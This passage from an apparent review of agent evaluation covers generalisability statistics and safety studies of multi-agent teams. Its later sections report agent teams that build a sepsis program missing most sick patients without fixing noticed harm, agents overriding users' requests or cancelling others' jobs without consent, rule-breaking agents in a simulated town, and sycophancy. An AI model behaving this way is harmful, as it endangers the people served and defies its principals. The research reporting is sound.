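A new scaffold or a later generation of agents can change the relation between the subset score and the full score. If the change is the same for every agent, the predicted scores will be wrong but the agents' ranking will still be right. This cannot fully explain the falling R², because the lowest value comes from random splits, which involve no systematic change. Those estimates are also rough, since a fifth of the agents is only three to eight on most of the benchmarks.

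The correlations look better than they would for new tasks, since the subset is part of the benchmark it predicts. Imagine a benchmark in which solving one task reveals nothing about solving any other. Half of its tasks have a 50% success rate, and the rest have a rate of 10% or 90%. The scores on the first half would still correlate with the full scores at

√(0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09)) ≈ 0.86

because those tasks contribute most of the variation in the total. Real benchmarks have some relation between tasks, so the overlap does not account for everything, but it flatters the result.

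### When the two findings conflict

The two sets of results mostly concern different kinds of transfer. Ndzomga held out agents and predicted their ranking on a benchmark whose tasks were already familiar, which is the evidence a benchmark operator needs to place a new agent on an existing leaderboard. The AssetOpsBench organisers held out tasks and kept the entries the same. A developer who wants to use the top-ranked agent for new work needs this kind of evidence.

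They would conflict if both were about new tasks of the same kind, but even then the length of the test could explain much of the difference. If r is the average correlation between agents' results on any two tasks, scores on two separate sets of k tasks should correlate at about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, this gives 0.55 for 11 tasks, the number in each AssetOpsBench test, and 0.91 for 95 tasks, the number in Ndzomga's largest subset.

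The value of r depends on which agents are compared. It averages 0.30 on Terminal-Bench, where Ndzomga had 101 agents with many different base models, and at that value even 11 tasks would give a correlation of 0.83. If the agents are close in ability, r is smaller and the ranking is harder to reproduce. The AssetOpsBench entries shared a base model and most of their code. A developer choosing between a centralised and a decentralised team on one base model is making a similar comparison, so high correlations from a broad leaderboard are little evidence that the developer's ranking would be reproducible.

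The formula assumes that both sets of tasks come from the same domain. In a new domain, an interaction between system and domain can change the order of the systems, however many tasks there are. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most pairs of architectures swap places between Finance-Agent and PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues argue that relative rankings hold even where absolute predictions fail, and cite the 87% figure. That figure comes from within domains, so it cannot support a claim about new ones.

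Rankings across different benchmarks seem to fall in between. Patel and colleagues cite Exgentic, an analysis of general-purpose agents in which rankings on six benchmarks had correlations of 0.32 to 0.85. Interpreting the low end of that range also requires the correlation between two halves of each benchmark. If that were 0.9, a correlation of 0.32 between benchmarks would mean that different agents are good at different kinds of work. If it were 0.4, the benchmarks would be too short to rank the agents reliably.

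## Estimating how much of a score depends on the test conditions

A held-out test checks whether a result holds under one particular change of conditions. It does not show how much of a score depends on the conditions in general, or whether an evaluator should spend extra money on more tasks, domains or base models. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, is a method for estimating the first and guiding the second.

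### Splitting the variance

The evaluator chooses what to compare, such as several team designs, then lists the conditions across which the conclusion should hold, such as domains and tasks. After testing every system in several domains, the evaluator splits the variance of the scores into parts. System variance, σ²_s, reflects lasting differences between the systems' average scores. System-by-domain variance, σ²_sd, reflects how much those differences change from one domain to another. This interaction is behind most of the reversals described so far. The residual, σ²_e, covers differences on single tasks and luck.

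With n_d domains and n_t tasks in each, the generalisability coefficient is

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sd / n_d + σ²_e / (n_d × n_t))

A G of 1 means the comparison would give the same result with any other domains and tasks of the same kind. G is roughly the correlation to expect between scores from two evaluations of the same size, each with its own domains and tasks.

Suppose the system variance is 4, the system-by-domain variance 12 and the residual 40.

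| Domains | Tasks per domain | Total tasks | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.71 |

Using ten times as many tasks raises the coefficient by only 0.02, because it shrinks only the residual term, which was already 0.4. The system-by-domain term stays at 12/2 = 6, so the coefficient stays below 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40 however many tasks the evaluator adds. Spreading the original 100 tasks over ten domains instead of two cuts the system-by-domain term to 1.2.

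The formula leaves out differences in difficulty between domains, which affect absolute scores but not comparisons. If these differences add a variance of 20, the coefficient for absolute scores is only 0.20 with two domains of 50 tasks each and 0.53 with ten domains of 10 tasks each.

#### Fixed and random conditions

These calculations treat the domains as random, meaning that they stand for a larger set of domains. A company that only ever does these two kinds of work can treat them as fixed. How a system does on each of them is then part of what the company wants to know, so the system-by-domain term counts as signal:

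G = (4 + 6) / (4 + 6 + 0.4) = 0.96

The same 100 tasks therefore give excellent evidence about which design is better at these two kinds of work, but little about which is better in general.

Repeated runs can also create false confidence. Kishore (2026) illustrates this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated data in which language models grade 120 pieces of writing. When one model graded with one prompt several times, the grades agreed almost perfectly (0.93). But the coefficient for a single grade was 0.74 once other models and prompt wordings counted as equally acceptable. Five runs of the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Likewise, a study that repeats each team's run with several random seeds measures only how well the result repeats in one configuration.

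### What limits an agent leaderboard

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Their data cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The study compares scaffolds rather than team architectures, but a team's pipeline could take the scaffold's place in the formulas.

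Differences in difficulty between benchmarks, and between tasks within them, accounted for about 60% of the variance in outcomes. Consistent differences between models accounted for 3%, and consistent differences between scaffolds for 4%. The rest was interactions and residual variation. These shares are on a log-odds scale, so they do not translate directly into percentage points of success.

Most of that difficulty cancels out in a ranking, but the ranking's reliability still depends on whether it compares complete systems (a model in a particular scaffold) or models across scaffolds. The table gives the coefficient for both.

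| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| tau-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

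Adding more Online-Mind2Web tasks would make the ranking of systems slightly more precise, but the ranking of models would remain just as unreliable. Tau-bench Airline would benefit the most from more tasks, but even there the gain for models is only 0.10. The high coefficients for systems do not support conclusions about other domains, because they only estimate how well results generalise to new tasks from the same benchmark.

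Pooling benchmarks helps much more. With the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project that the coefficient for ranking models rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Their estimates show roughly why. The variance is 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model by benchmark, 0.13 for model by scaffold and 0.30 for the three-way interaction. With one scaffold and very many tasks, one benchmark gives

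0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) ≈ 0.47

and nine benchmarks give

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27/9 + 0.13 + 0.30/9) ≈ 0.76

With only one scaffold, even an unlimited number of benchmarks would only reach 0.82, because each model's advantage in that scaffold would remain. Testing the nine benchmarks with three scaffolds would reach about 0.88.

Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a coefficient of 0.71.

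These are projections from a fitted model, but Hardy and colleagues also checked their estimates of the models' abilities against four outside benchmarks. Their estimates had an average Kendall's tau of 0.79 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and none of the four differences in tau was clearly distinguishable from zero.

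### Separating the model from the scaffold

Item response theory, which testing organisations use to score exams such as the SAT, offers another way to split a score. In its simplest form, the probability that an agent with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Task difficulty has its own term, so agents that attempted different tasks can be placed on one scale. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats a coding agent's ability as the sum of its model's and its scaffold's abilities, which allows predictions for untested combinations of the two. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) adds a term for each combination, to allow for scaffolds that suit some models better than others.

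Bulut fitted this version to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, each with 500 tasks. The model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular combination of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard has far more overlap, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

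The combination term is small but not negligible. In a scaffold by the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, while GPT-4o got one of its worst, 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. The term also includes random variation between runs and unrecorded differences between versions of a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs every model in every scaffold several times, so it can separate the variation between runs into its own term.

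#### Why the shares disagree

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that, on long tasks with comparable frontier models, scaffolds often cause at least as much variance as models. Bulut's variance shares seem to contradict this, while Hardy and colleagues' seem to support it. Hardy and colleagues' main estimates, from a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, imply that models account for 27% of the variance between systems, scaffolds for 49% and combinations of the two for 24%.

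The variance shares differ partly because the datasets contain different models. Bulut's runs date from October 2023 to September 2026 and solve between 0.4% and 79% of the tasks. When a sample mixes weak old models with strong new ones, differences between models will account for most of the variation in scores. The scaffold matters relatively more when the models are of similar strength. A variance share therefore depends on the sample as well as the technology, and a share from a broad leaderboard does not apply to a choice between three current models.

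Hardy and colleagues also had little data here. That subset covered 24 models and two scaffolds in 26 combinations, so only two models ran in both scaffolds. When they analysed the same results with a different estimation method, the model's share was 65% instead of 27%.

#### Predicting new combinations and new benchmarks

Item-response models predict success rates well for new pairings of a language model and a scaffold when they have data on each but not on the two together. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut's item-response model was off by 7.4 percentage points on average for such pairings. Averaging the same language model's other runs was off by 7.2 points, so information about the scaffold did not improve the prediction there. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the errors were 4.1 points for the item-response model and 4.9 for the average. When either the language model or the scaffold was new, the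 item-response model's error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks.

Agents' results are harder to predict on new benchmarks than on familiar ones. Ge and colleagues predicted which tasks agents would solve on a benchmark they had left out, using the task descriptions to estimate difficulty. Their best ROC-AUC scores were 0.70 and 0.74 on two coding benchmarks, compared with 0.91 for a version fitted to the actual results. On familiar benchmarks with new combinations of model and scaffold, the scores were about 0.93. The lower scores on left-out benchmarks could come from poor estimates of difficulty, changes in the agents' relative abilities, or both.

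A deeper problem for agent teams is that Ge and colleagues give each model and each scaffold one ability that applies on every benchmark. If a pipeline takes the scaffold's place, a centralised team must be either better than a single agent everywhere or worse everywhere, so their statistical model cannot represent the reversal between Finance-Agent and PlanCraft. Adding a term for each pairing of pipeline and domain would solve this, but the term for a new domain would be unknown. Ge and colleagues also exclude agents that use several language models. They suggest giving each such group a joint ability and treating the interactions between its models as part of the scaffold, but the effect of teamwork would still be the same in every domain.

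### What six domains reveal about a seventh

The experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in the section on task domains, offers a chance to apply these ideas to teams. Relative to a single agent, the centralised team's performance changed by +80.8%, −1.2%, +0.2%, −50.3%, −3.1% and −19.2% on the six benchmarks. The mean is 1.2% and the standard deviation is about 43 percentage points. If the gains follow a normal distribution and a seventh domain comes from the same population, a 95% prediction interval for its gain is

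1.2 ± 2.57 × 43.4 × √(1 + 1/6)

or roughly −119% to +122%. The factor 2.57 allows for estimating the standard deviation from only six values, and the 1/6 allows for error in the mean. A confidence interval for the average gain over all such domains would be narrower, at −44% to +47%, but a developer with one new domain needs the prediction interval.

The lower end is impossible because a success rate cannot fall by more than 100%, so the assumption that the gains are normally distributed is also wrong. Four of the six gains are between −20% and +1%, with one far below and one far above, which does not look much like a bell curve.

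Taking logarithms of the ratio of the team's score to the single agent's removes the impossible values below −100%. The interval then runs from about −70% to +199%. The upper end is still impossible if the single agent already solves more than a third of the tasks, because the team's score would have to exceed 100%.

A cruder method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the seventh domain is no different in kind from the other six, its gain is equally likely to rank anywhere among the seven. The chance that it is the highest or the lowest is 2/7, so the observed range, −50.3% to +80.8%, is a 71% prediction interval. Kim and colleagues would have needed 39 domains for the observed range to be a 95% interval.

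Kim and colleagues report a mean change of −0.3% across all four team designs, with an interval from −58.7% to +77.2%. They label it a 95% confidence interval, but its ends match the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their 24 averages (four designs on six benchmarks). It describes the spread of those averages and doesn't account for how few domains they tested.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the generalisability coefficient. Over the six benchmarks, the single agent averages 45.5%, the centralised team 44.0% and the independent team 38.0%. The mean square for architecture (95) is smaller than the mean square for the interaction between architecture and benchmark (125). The standard estimate of the system variance is therefore (95 − 125)/6 = −5, which is treated as zero in practice, so the coefficient is also zero. The three architectures may still differ on average over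 a wider set of domains. But if the choice of benchmarks counts as a source of error, these six provide no evidence of an overall ranking, even though the independent team averages 7.5 points less than the single agent.

### Benchmarks are not random draws

All these calculations assume that the tested domains represent some population of domains. But researchers choose existing benchmarks that they can afford to run and that suit their question. They can't sample at random, because nobody has a list of everything people might ask agents to do. Kim and colleagues, for example, deliberately chose tasks on which a model does badly in a single reply. Scaffolds have the same problem, because developers often build them together with the benchmark they will run on, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge.

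The direction of the resulting error is hard to know. Researchers who look for contrasting benchmarks will tend to overestimate the variation between domains, while those who use four sets of school mathematics problems will underestimate it. A "95%" interval for a new domain is therefore only as reliable as the argument that the domain resembles the tested ones.

The interval ignores what a developer knows about the new task. If the task's steps clearly depend on one another, as in PlanCraft, a gain of 80% is much less plausible. A measured task feature that predicted the gain would narrow the interval, but none of the features Kim and colleagues measured predicts the gain reliably across their six benchmarks.

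Variance estimates based on only a few conditions are unstable, even when the population is well defined. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. In the pooled analysis by Hardy and colleagues, the interval for the model-by-scaffold variance puts the ceiling with one scaffold anywhere from about 0.6 to almost 1. When they left out CORE-Bench Hard, the projected signal fell below twice the error, equivalent to a coefficient under 0.67. The projection of 0.75 therefore depends a good deal on one of the nine benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applies the theory to safety scores, reports a coefficient of 0.58 in one analysis of a few models, scaffolds and benchmarks, with an interval from 0 to 0.87.

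Errors in the data can affect these estimates as much as the number of conditions does. Bulut found two runs whose files marked all or most tasks as failures, although the reported scores were 69.6% and 52.8%. Including them would have raised the variance for combinations of model and scaffold from 0.29 to 1.67.

The standard deviation of the six centralised-team gains is just as uncertain. Under the same doubtful assumption of normality, its 95% interval runs from about 27 to 107 percentage points. Even if it were 27, a new domain's gain could plausibly be more than 50 points above or below the average. The exact width of the prediction interval is unreliable, but judging by these data, the average gain would be a useful forecast only if it came from a much larger and more consistent set of domains.

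## Whether safety findings carry over to other agent teams

Safety findings about agent teams also come from a few domains and models. How much that matters depends on whether the claim is that a failure can happen (an existence claim), that it happens in a certain share of runs (a rate claim), or that it does not happen (an absence claim).

Testing a single setting can show that a safety failure is possible. If one team of agents builds a medical program that misses most of the sick patients, then agent teams can fail this way, even if other teams don't. How often a failure occurs depends on the tasks, models and pipelines tested, just as performance gains do. The hardest claim to establish is that a failure never occurs, because a single counterexample refutes it.

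A failure that never occurs in n independent runs has a rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 runs without the failure, the rate is probably below 1%, but only in the settings those runs covered. If the 300 runs came from four domains picked at random, the failure could still occur in as many as 53% of all domains, because at that rate four random domains would all be free of it 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 random domains without a failure.

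### Safety scores with different scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras measured how much a model's scaffold changes its safety score. Six models answered the same questions directly and in three scaffolds. ReAct lets one agent reason and use simple tools over several steps. The "multi-agent" scaffold adds a critic that reviews the agent's answer, which the agent may then revise once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the results in a last call. The four benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

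Across 60,112 answers, the share counted as safe was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The critic's small overall drop combines gains and losses. It raised truthfulness by 4.1 percentage points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the text gives a clear answer.

A scaffold can also have opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

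Some of the damage from map-reduce is a measurement artefact. Most of the questions are multiple choice, but the model calls that answered parts of a question rarely saw the options. When Gringras added the options to those calls on a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

#### Ranking models by safety

A company choosing a model might want to rank the candidates by a single safety score. Gringras estimated how reproducible such a ranking would be, using the generalisability coefficient from the previous section, and got 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. (The coefficient of 0.58 in that section came from an analysis without the sycophancy benchmark.) With only five models, the interval is too wide to show whether the ranking is pure noise or quite reliable.

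The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for 58.8% of the variance in this analysis. Consistent differences between models account for only about 6%, calculated from the published coefficients. The interaction explains just 1.9% of the variation in individual answers, but most of that variation is noise that averages out over hundreds of questions, so the 58.8% figure is the relevant one for a ranking.

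With the same four benchmarks, even unlimited scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to about 0.29. Gringras projects 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

The scores contain an example of the problem. Without a scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro comes first with 89.6% and Opus 4.6 second with 85.2%. But Gemini has no valid results for sycophancy, the hardest benchmark, on which no model scored above 49%. Opus must therefore have averaged at least about 94% on the other three benchmarks, which is higher than Gemini's score.

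The setup behind these results also differs greatly from most agent teams. The "multi-agent" scaffold is one model and its critic answering short questions, with no files to edit or work to divide.

### Diffusion of responsibility

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested larger teams on longer tasks. In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but no program can do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program within budget can treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, which is half the number who have sepsis (28). In another task, agents build a news recommender that has to balance limiting misinformation against getting views.

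The single agent and the team faced the same trade-off. The team had a project manager and eight coders. Each coder wrote one module and had no direct link to the other coders. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each configuration about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

On the sepsis task, the safety score is the share of cases caught. With Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Mythos Preview therefore had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, although the sizes of the gaps can't be compared across tasks because the two scores measure different things. Testing Mythos Preview only on the recommender would not have revealed its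 large gap on the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a team can be far less cautious than a single agent running on the same model. They don't show how large the gap typically is, because the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap, and both tasks force a choice between safety and another goal.

They attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. In a regression over the sepsis runs, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the regression included whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

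That fits the explanation well, but the language model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final score. Although its instructions required a quotation as evidence for every label, the score may still have influenced which behaviours it labelled. The explanation also carried over less well than the gap did. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

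#### Which remedies worked

The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back into the range of the single agents. On the recommender, it left a gap of 8 points with Opus 4.6 and at most a few points with the other models. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did code review, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

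Srinivasan and colleagues also tested the remedy on teams of 11 and 12 agents in another domain, writing consulting proposals. The ten scenarios ranged from waste management at a car plant to getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding the document raised it further. This is some evidence that the remedy transfers between domains, but most of the other models showed little gap between team and single-agent scores on this task, and nobody has yet tried the remedy on another company's models.

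### Agents that serve different people

The agents in the coding teams all shared one goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent had its own user, and the users' requests competed for a shared resource. The paper compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. The last two columns give results for Claude Opus 5, with team members able to message each other.

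| Environment | What the users share | Agents per team | Scenarios | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A computing budget | 4–16 | 25 | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Testing time before a software release | 4 | 3 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 17–52 | 24 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | 4–16 | 25 | About twice the team's rate | – |

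In the first two environments, the percentages are shares of the best achievable value. In the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In the personal assistant environment, the outcome is whether the final order follows one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

Paliskara and colleagues tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but only two Claude models in the merge queue. Teams did worse in all four environments, so the direction of the result does not depend on one setting. The size of the gap varied much more. In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol's team trailed the coordinator by 4.0 points when each patient gave all the facts in one call, and by 35.7 points when the facts arrived over several calls.

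Communication helped teams in one environment and hurt them in another. In the API key environment, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best value when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 69.5% with messaging and 81.0% without it. The clinic's agents could also read shared patient notes, so being unable to message each other hurt them less.

Whether a remedy worked also depended on the environment. Adding a team lead helped at every team size in the API key environment, and some teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. In the personal assistant environment, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with only a lead allowed to check out. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 47.4% of the time, hardly better than the 45.5% from an unchanged rerun. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%.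 Failures there usually came from an agent ordering too early, and a lead can make that mistake as easily as any other agent. The safety lead that worked for Srinivasan and colleagues may therefore be the right remedy where no agent is responsible for the outcome, but of little use where messages arrive too late.

Not finding a failure in one environment doesn't show that similar failures are rare in another. In the API key environment, Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent. There were 22 scenarios with usable Opus 5 data, which at the default of 20 runs each gives about 440 runs, enough to put the rate there below 1%. In the personal assistant environment, Opus 5 teams overrode the user's request at least once in 72% of runs. The two measures differ, and a language model judged consent in the first. Still, someone who read only the API key results could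 easily have concluded that Opus 5 leaves other users' choices alone.

The scenarios are designed to create competition, so their failure rates do not predict how often agents would fail in real clinics or when managing real shared budgets. A coordinator is also not always an option, because people who bring their own agents may not have one in common.

### Conformity in debates

Developers often count on agents to catch each other's mistakes, which fails if the agents simply agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of one model debate for three rounds. They report six figures for conformity, the share of agents that adopted the most common answer from the previous round, and the highest is 85.5%.

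| Model | Hard arithmetic problems | Hard exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4% | 70.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.5% | 80.5% |

Ministral's conformity rate is three times as high on the other benchmark as on arithmetic. If the three models had been tested only on arithmetic, Ministral would have appeared to be by far the least conformist.

The 85.5% figure also does not measure the effect of peer pressure. Qwen agents that revised their answers to the exam questions without seeing other agents' answers agreed 81.7% of the time, compared with 90.1% after a debate. On arithmetic, debate reduced agreement among the Ministral agents from 55.2% to 42.3%.

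Debate was less accurate than separate self-correction in all six cases, although the difference was not statistically significant for Llama. Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusion to teams of identical small models without assigned roles. Wynn and colleagues also saw agents abandon correct answers, so there is solid evidence that this can happen in debate. How often it happens could be quite different for a team of current frontier models, and five of the six figures come from samples of only 100 questions.

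### How well the MAST labels hold elsewhere

Saying that a list of failure types generalises means only that its categories are adequate for describing other systems. MAST, which So and colleagues used to classify errors in optimised pipelines, is a widely used example. Its developers examined logs from seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks, helped by six expert annotators who compared their labels and refined the definitions. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the specification or design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

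The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The accompanying dataset, *MAD*, has 1,642 labelled logs, while its file for the human agreement study has 19. The high agreement means that trained people can apply the labels consistently to these systems, but it isn't evidence that the labels cover the failures of other systems.

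Two later papers test this on a small scale. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of them, compares three failures of forecasting teams with the MAST list. Two clearly fit the list. In one, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view, and in the other, later agents did not check whether earlier evidence had any substance. The third, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, has no clear match.

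*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their own private information, whereas MAST was developed from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Two of the paper's five failure modes for finding and delegating to other agents have no MAST counterpart; in one of them, an agent never discovers that another agent has the needed ability. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. MAST is therefore a reasonable checklist for teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace, but it is incomplete for agents that belong to different people.

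The share of labels in a category is also easy to mistake for a failure rate. So and colleagues found that 59.1% of errors involved roles and messages, but a run could contain such an error and still reach the right answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which offers another taxonomy, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same communication problems occur in runs that succeed.

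### Thin coverage and staged testing

Many kinds of risk have hardly any evaluations to generalise from. A survey that began with 500 Google Scholar results found 32 papers on evaluating multi-agent systems. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination and about half measured conflict between agents with different goals. Only five measured collusion, all in party games such as Avalon and Werewolf. Three papers covered persuasion, one autonomy and one AI research, and most of the other threats that AI companies plan for had no multi-agent evaluation. The survey is older than the 2026 studies above, and its counts are approximate because one person sorted the papers.

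Party games are a poor test of whether models would collude at work, because their rules reward deception. A model that plays well has the skills to collude but may not tend to use them elsewhere. Honest play would be equally weak evidence that the model would not collude when running a company's accounts.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report written with support from the Australian government, recommends testing in stages. An organisation starts with simulations and exposes the system to real consequences only gradually. Along the way, it compares the system with a suitable baseline, studies data from actual use and has people try to make it fail.

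Published safety studies of other agent teams are more useful for showing what could happen than how likely it is. An organisation can use them to decide which failures to look for, then measure how often those failures occur in its own team. A company whose agents approve refunds might first replay old requests, then have staff check every decision, and later let the agents settle small refunds alone. At each stage, it would be testing its own tasks, model and pipeline, so it would have to extrapolate much less from other teams' results.

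Staff checks can still miss rare failures. If staff check 300 decisions and find no serious errors, the rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, but in a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, that still allows up to 1,000. The estimate also applies only to the conditions under which staff checked the decisions, and those conditions change when the agents act without a check.

Reid and colleagues restrict their advice to organisations that control every agent in the system. A software company could follow it to test a coding team like the one with the safety lead, but a clinic whose patients bring their own agents could not, because it would not know which models those agents run on or when their owners replace them.

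## Stating the limits of a result and checking it in a new setting

A developer who reads that a team of agents beat a single agent needs to know the test conditions and whether the result will hold for other work. Researchers can describe the conditions in a scope statement, but checking whether the result holds in a new setting usually takes some measurement there.

### How four studies state their scope

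*Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) describes a program that saves tokens by merging several agents' calls into one, and returns to separate calls if quality falls too low. Ray tested pipelines of 5, 6, 8 and 14 agents in financial technology and software engineering, and lists creative writing, customer service and pipelines of 20 or more agents as unmeasured. Ray also discloses that the program merges agents only within groups and that no group had more than four agents, so the results cover merging up to four agents at a time, even in the 14-agent pipeline.

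Ray provides a calibration routine for untested domains, which is more useful than a warning that results may differ. The routine runs the pipeline with and without merging on representative tasks, then recommends quality thresholds for the operator to review.

However, a paper can state its scope well and still make incorrect claims within it. Ray reports quality scores 0.020 and 0.017 higher than those of a hand-built rival, and describes the first difference as larger than the smallest one the LLM judge can detect. That threshold is 0.030, so both gains are too small for the judge to detect. Ray also writes that the program without merging matched or exceeded the quality of both rival frameworks, but it scored 0.633 and one of them, DSPy, scored 0.749.

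Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested a method that repairs a failed run by returning to an earlier step and trying alternatives. Their benchmark, StateMAS, combines four architectures with four base models. To save money, they ran all 16 combinations on only 66 tasks, which free tools could solve. On the other 132 tasks, they used only the centralised architecture. They disclose this and say the method still needs testing on domain-specific tasks.

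The researchers completed half of the 3,168 possible runs. Their claim that the method works across architectures therefore depends on the 66 tasks. The method led its strongest rival in all 16 combinations on those tasks, but the smallest lead was 3.0 percentage points, or two tasks, and repeated runs with one model differed by as much.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers ran each configuration several times but report one representative run of each. They make no statistical claims about which model is best, and describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims.

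But their introduction lists as a finding that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, which is a causal claim. For example, agents running on Grok broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Only one run of each town was reported, though, and the all-Grok population died out within four days.

Kim and colleagues narrowed their claim between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint presents "quantitative scaling principles" and a "robust capability-saturation effect". The journal abstract instead presents a "practical selection rule" and a framework for use within a domain. Both versions use the same 260 configurations. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, but a developer still has to know which tasks and teams the rule covers.

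#### What a usable scope statement contains

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) suggests why statements about a result's limits are often vague. Researchers can list threats, meaning things that might go wrong elsewhere, without committing themselves to anything. Stating a licensing assumption, meaning what must be true for a result to carry over, invites criticism, so they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

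A usable statement gives the tested values of each factor, the combinations actually run, the assumption behind any wider claim and a result that would count against it. For the Finance-Agent result, it could read as follows:

> An orchestrator with three workers scored 28 points higher than a single agent on financial research questions, averaged over nine models from three companies. The team had a higher iteration limit than the single agent. We expect a gain on other research tasks that split into separate lines of enquiry. A loss on such tasks at equal budget would count against this prediction.

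A reader can test the third sentence, whereas "results may vary in other domains" is compatible with any outcome.

### Naming the exact comparison

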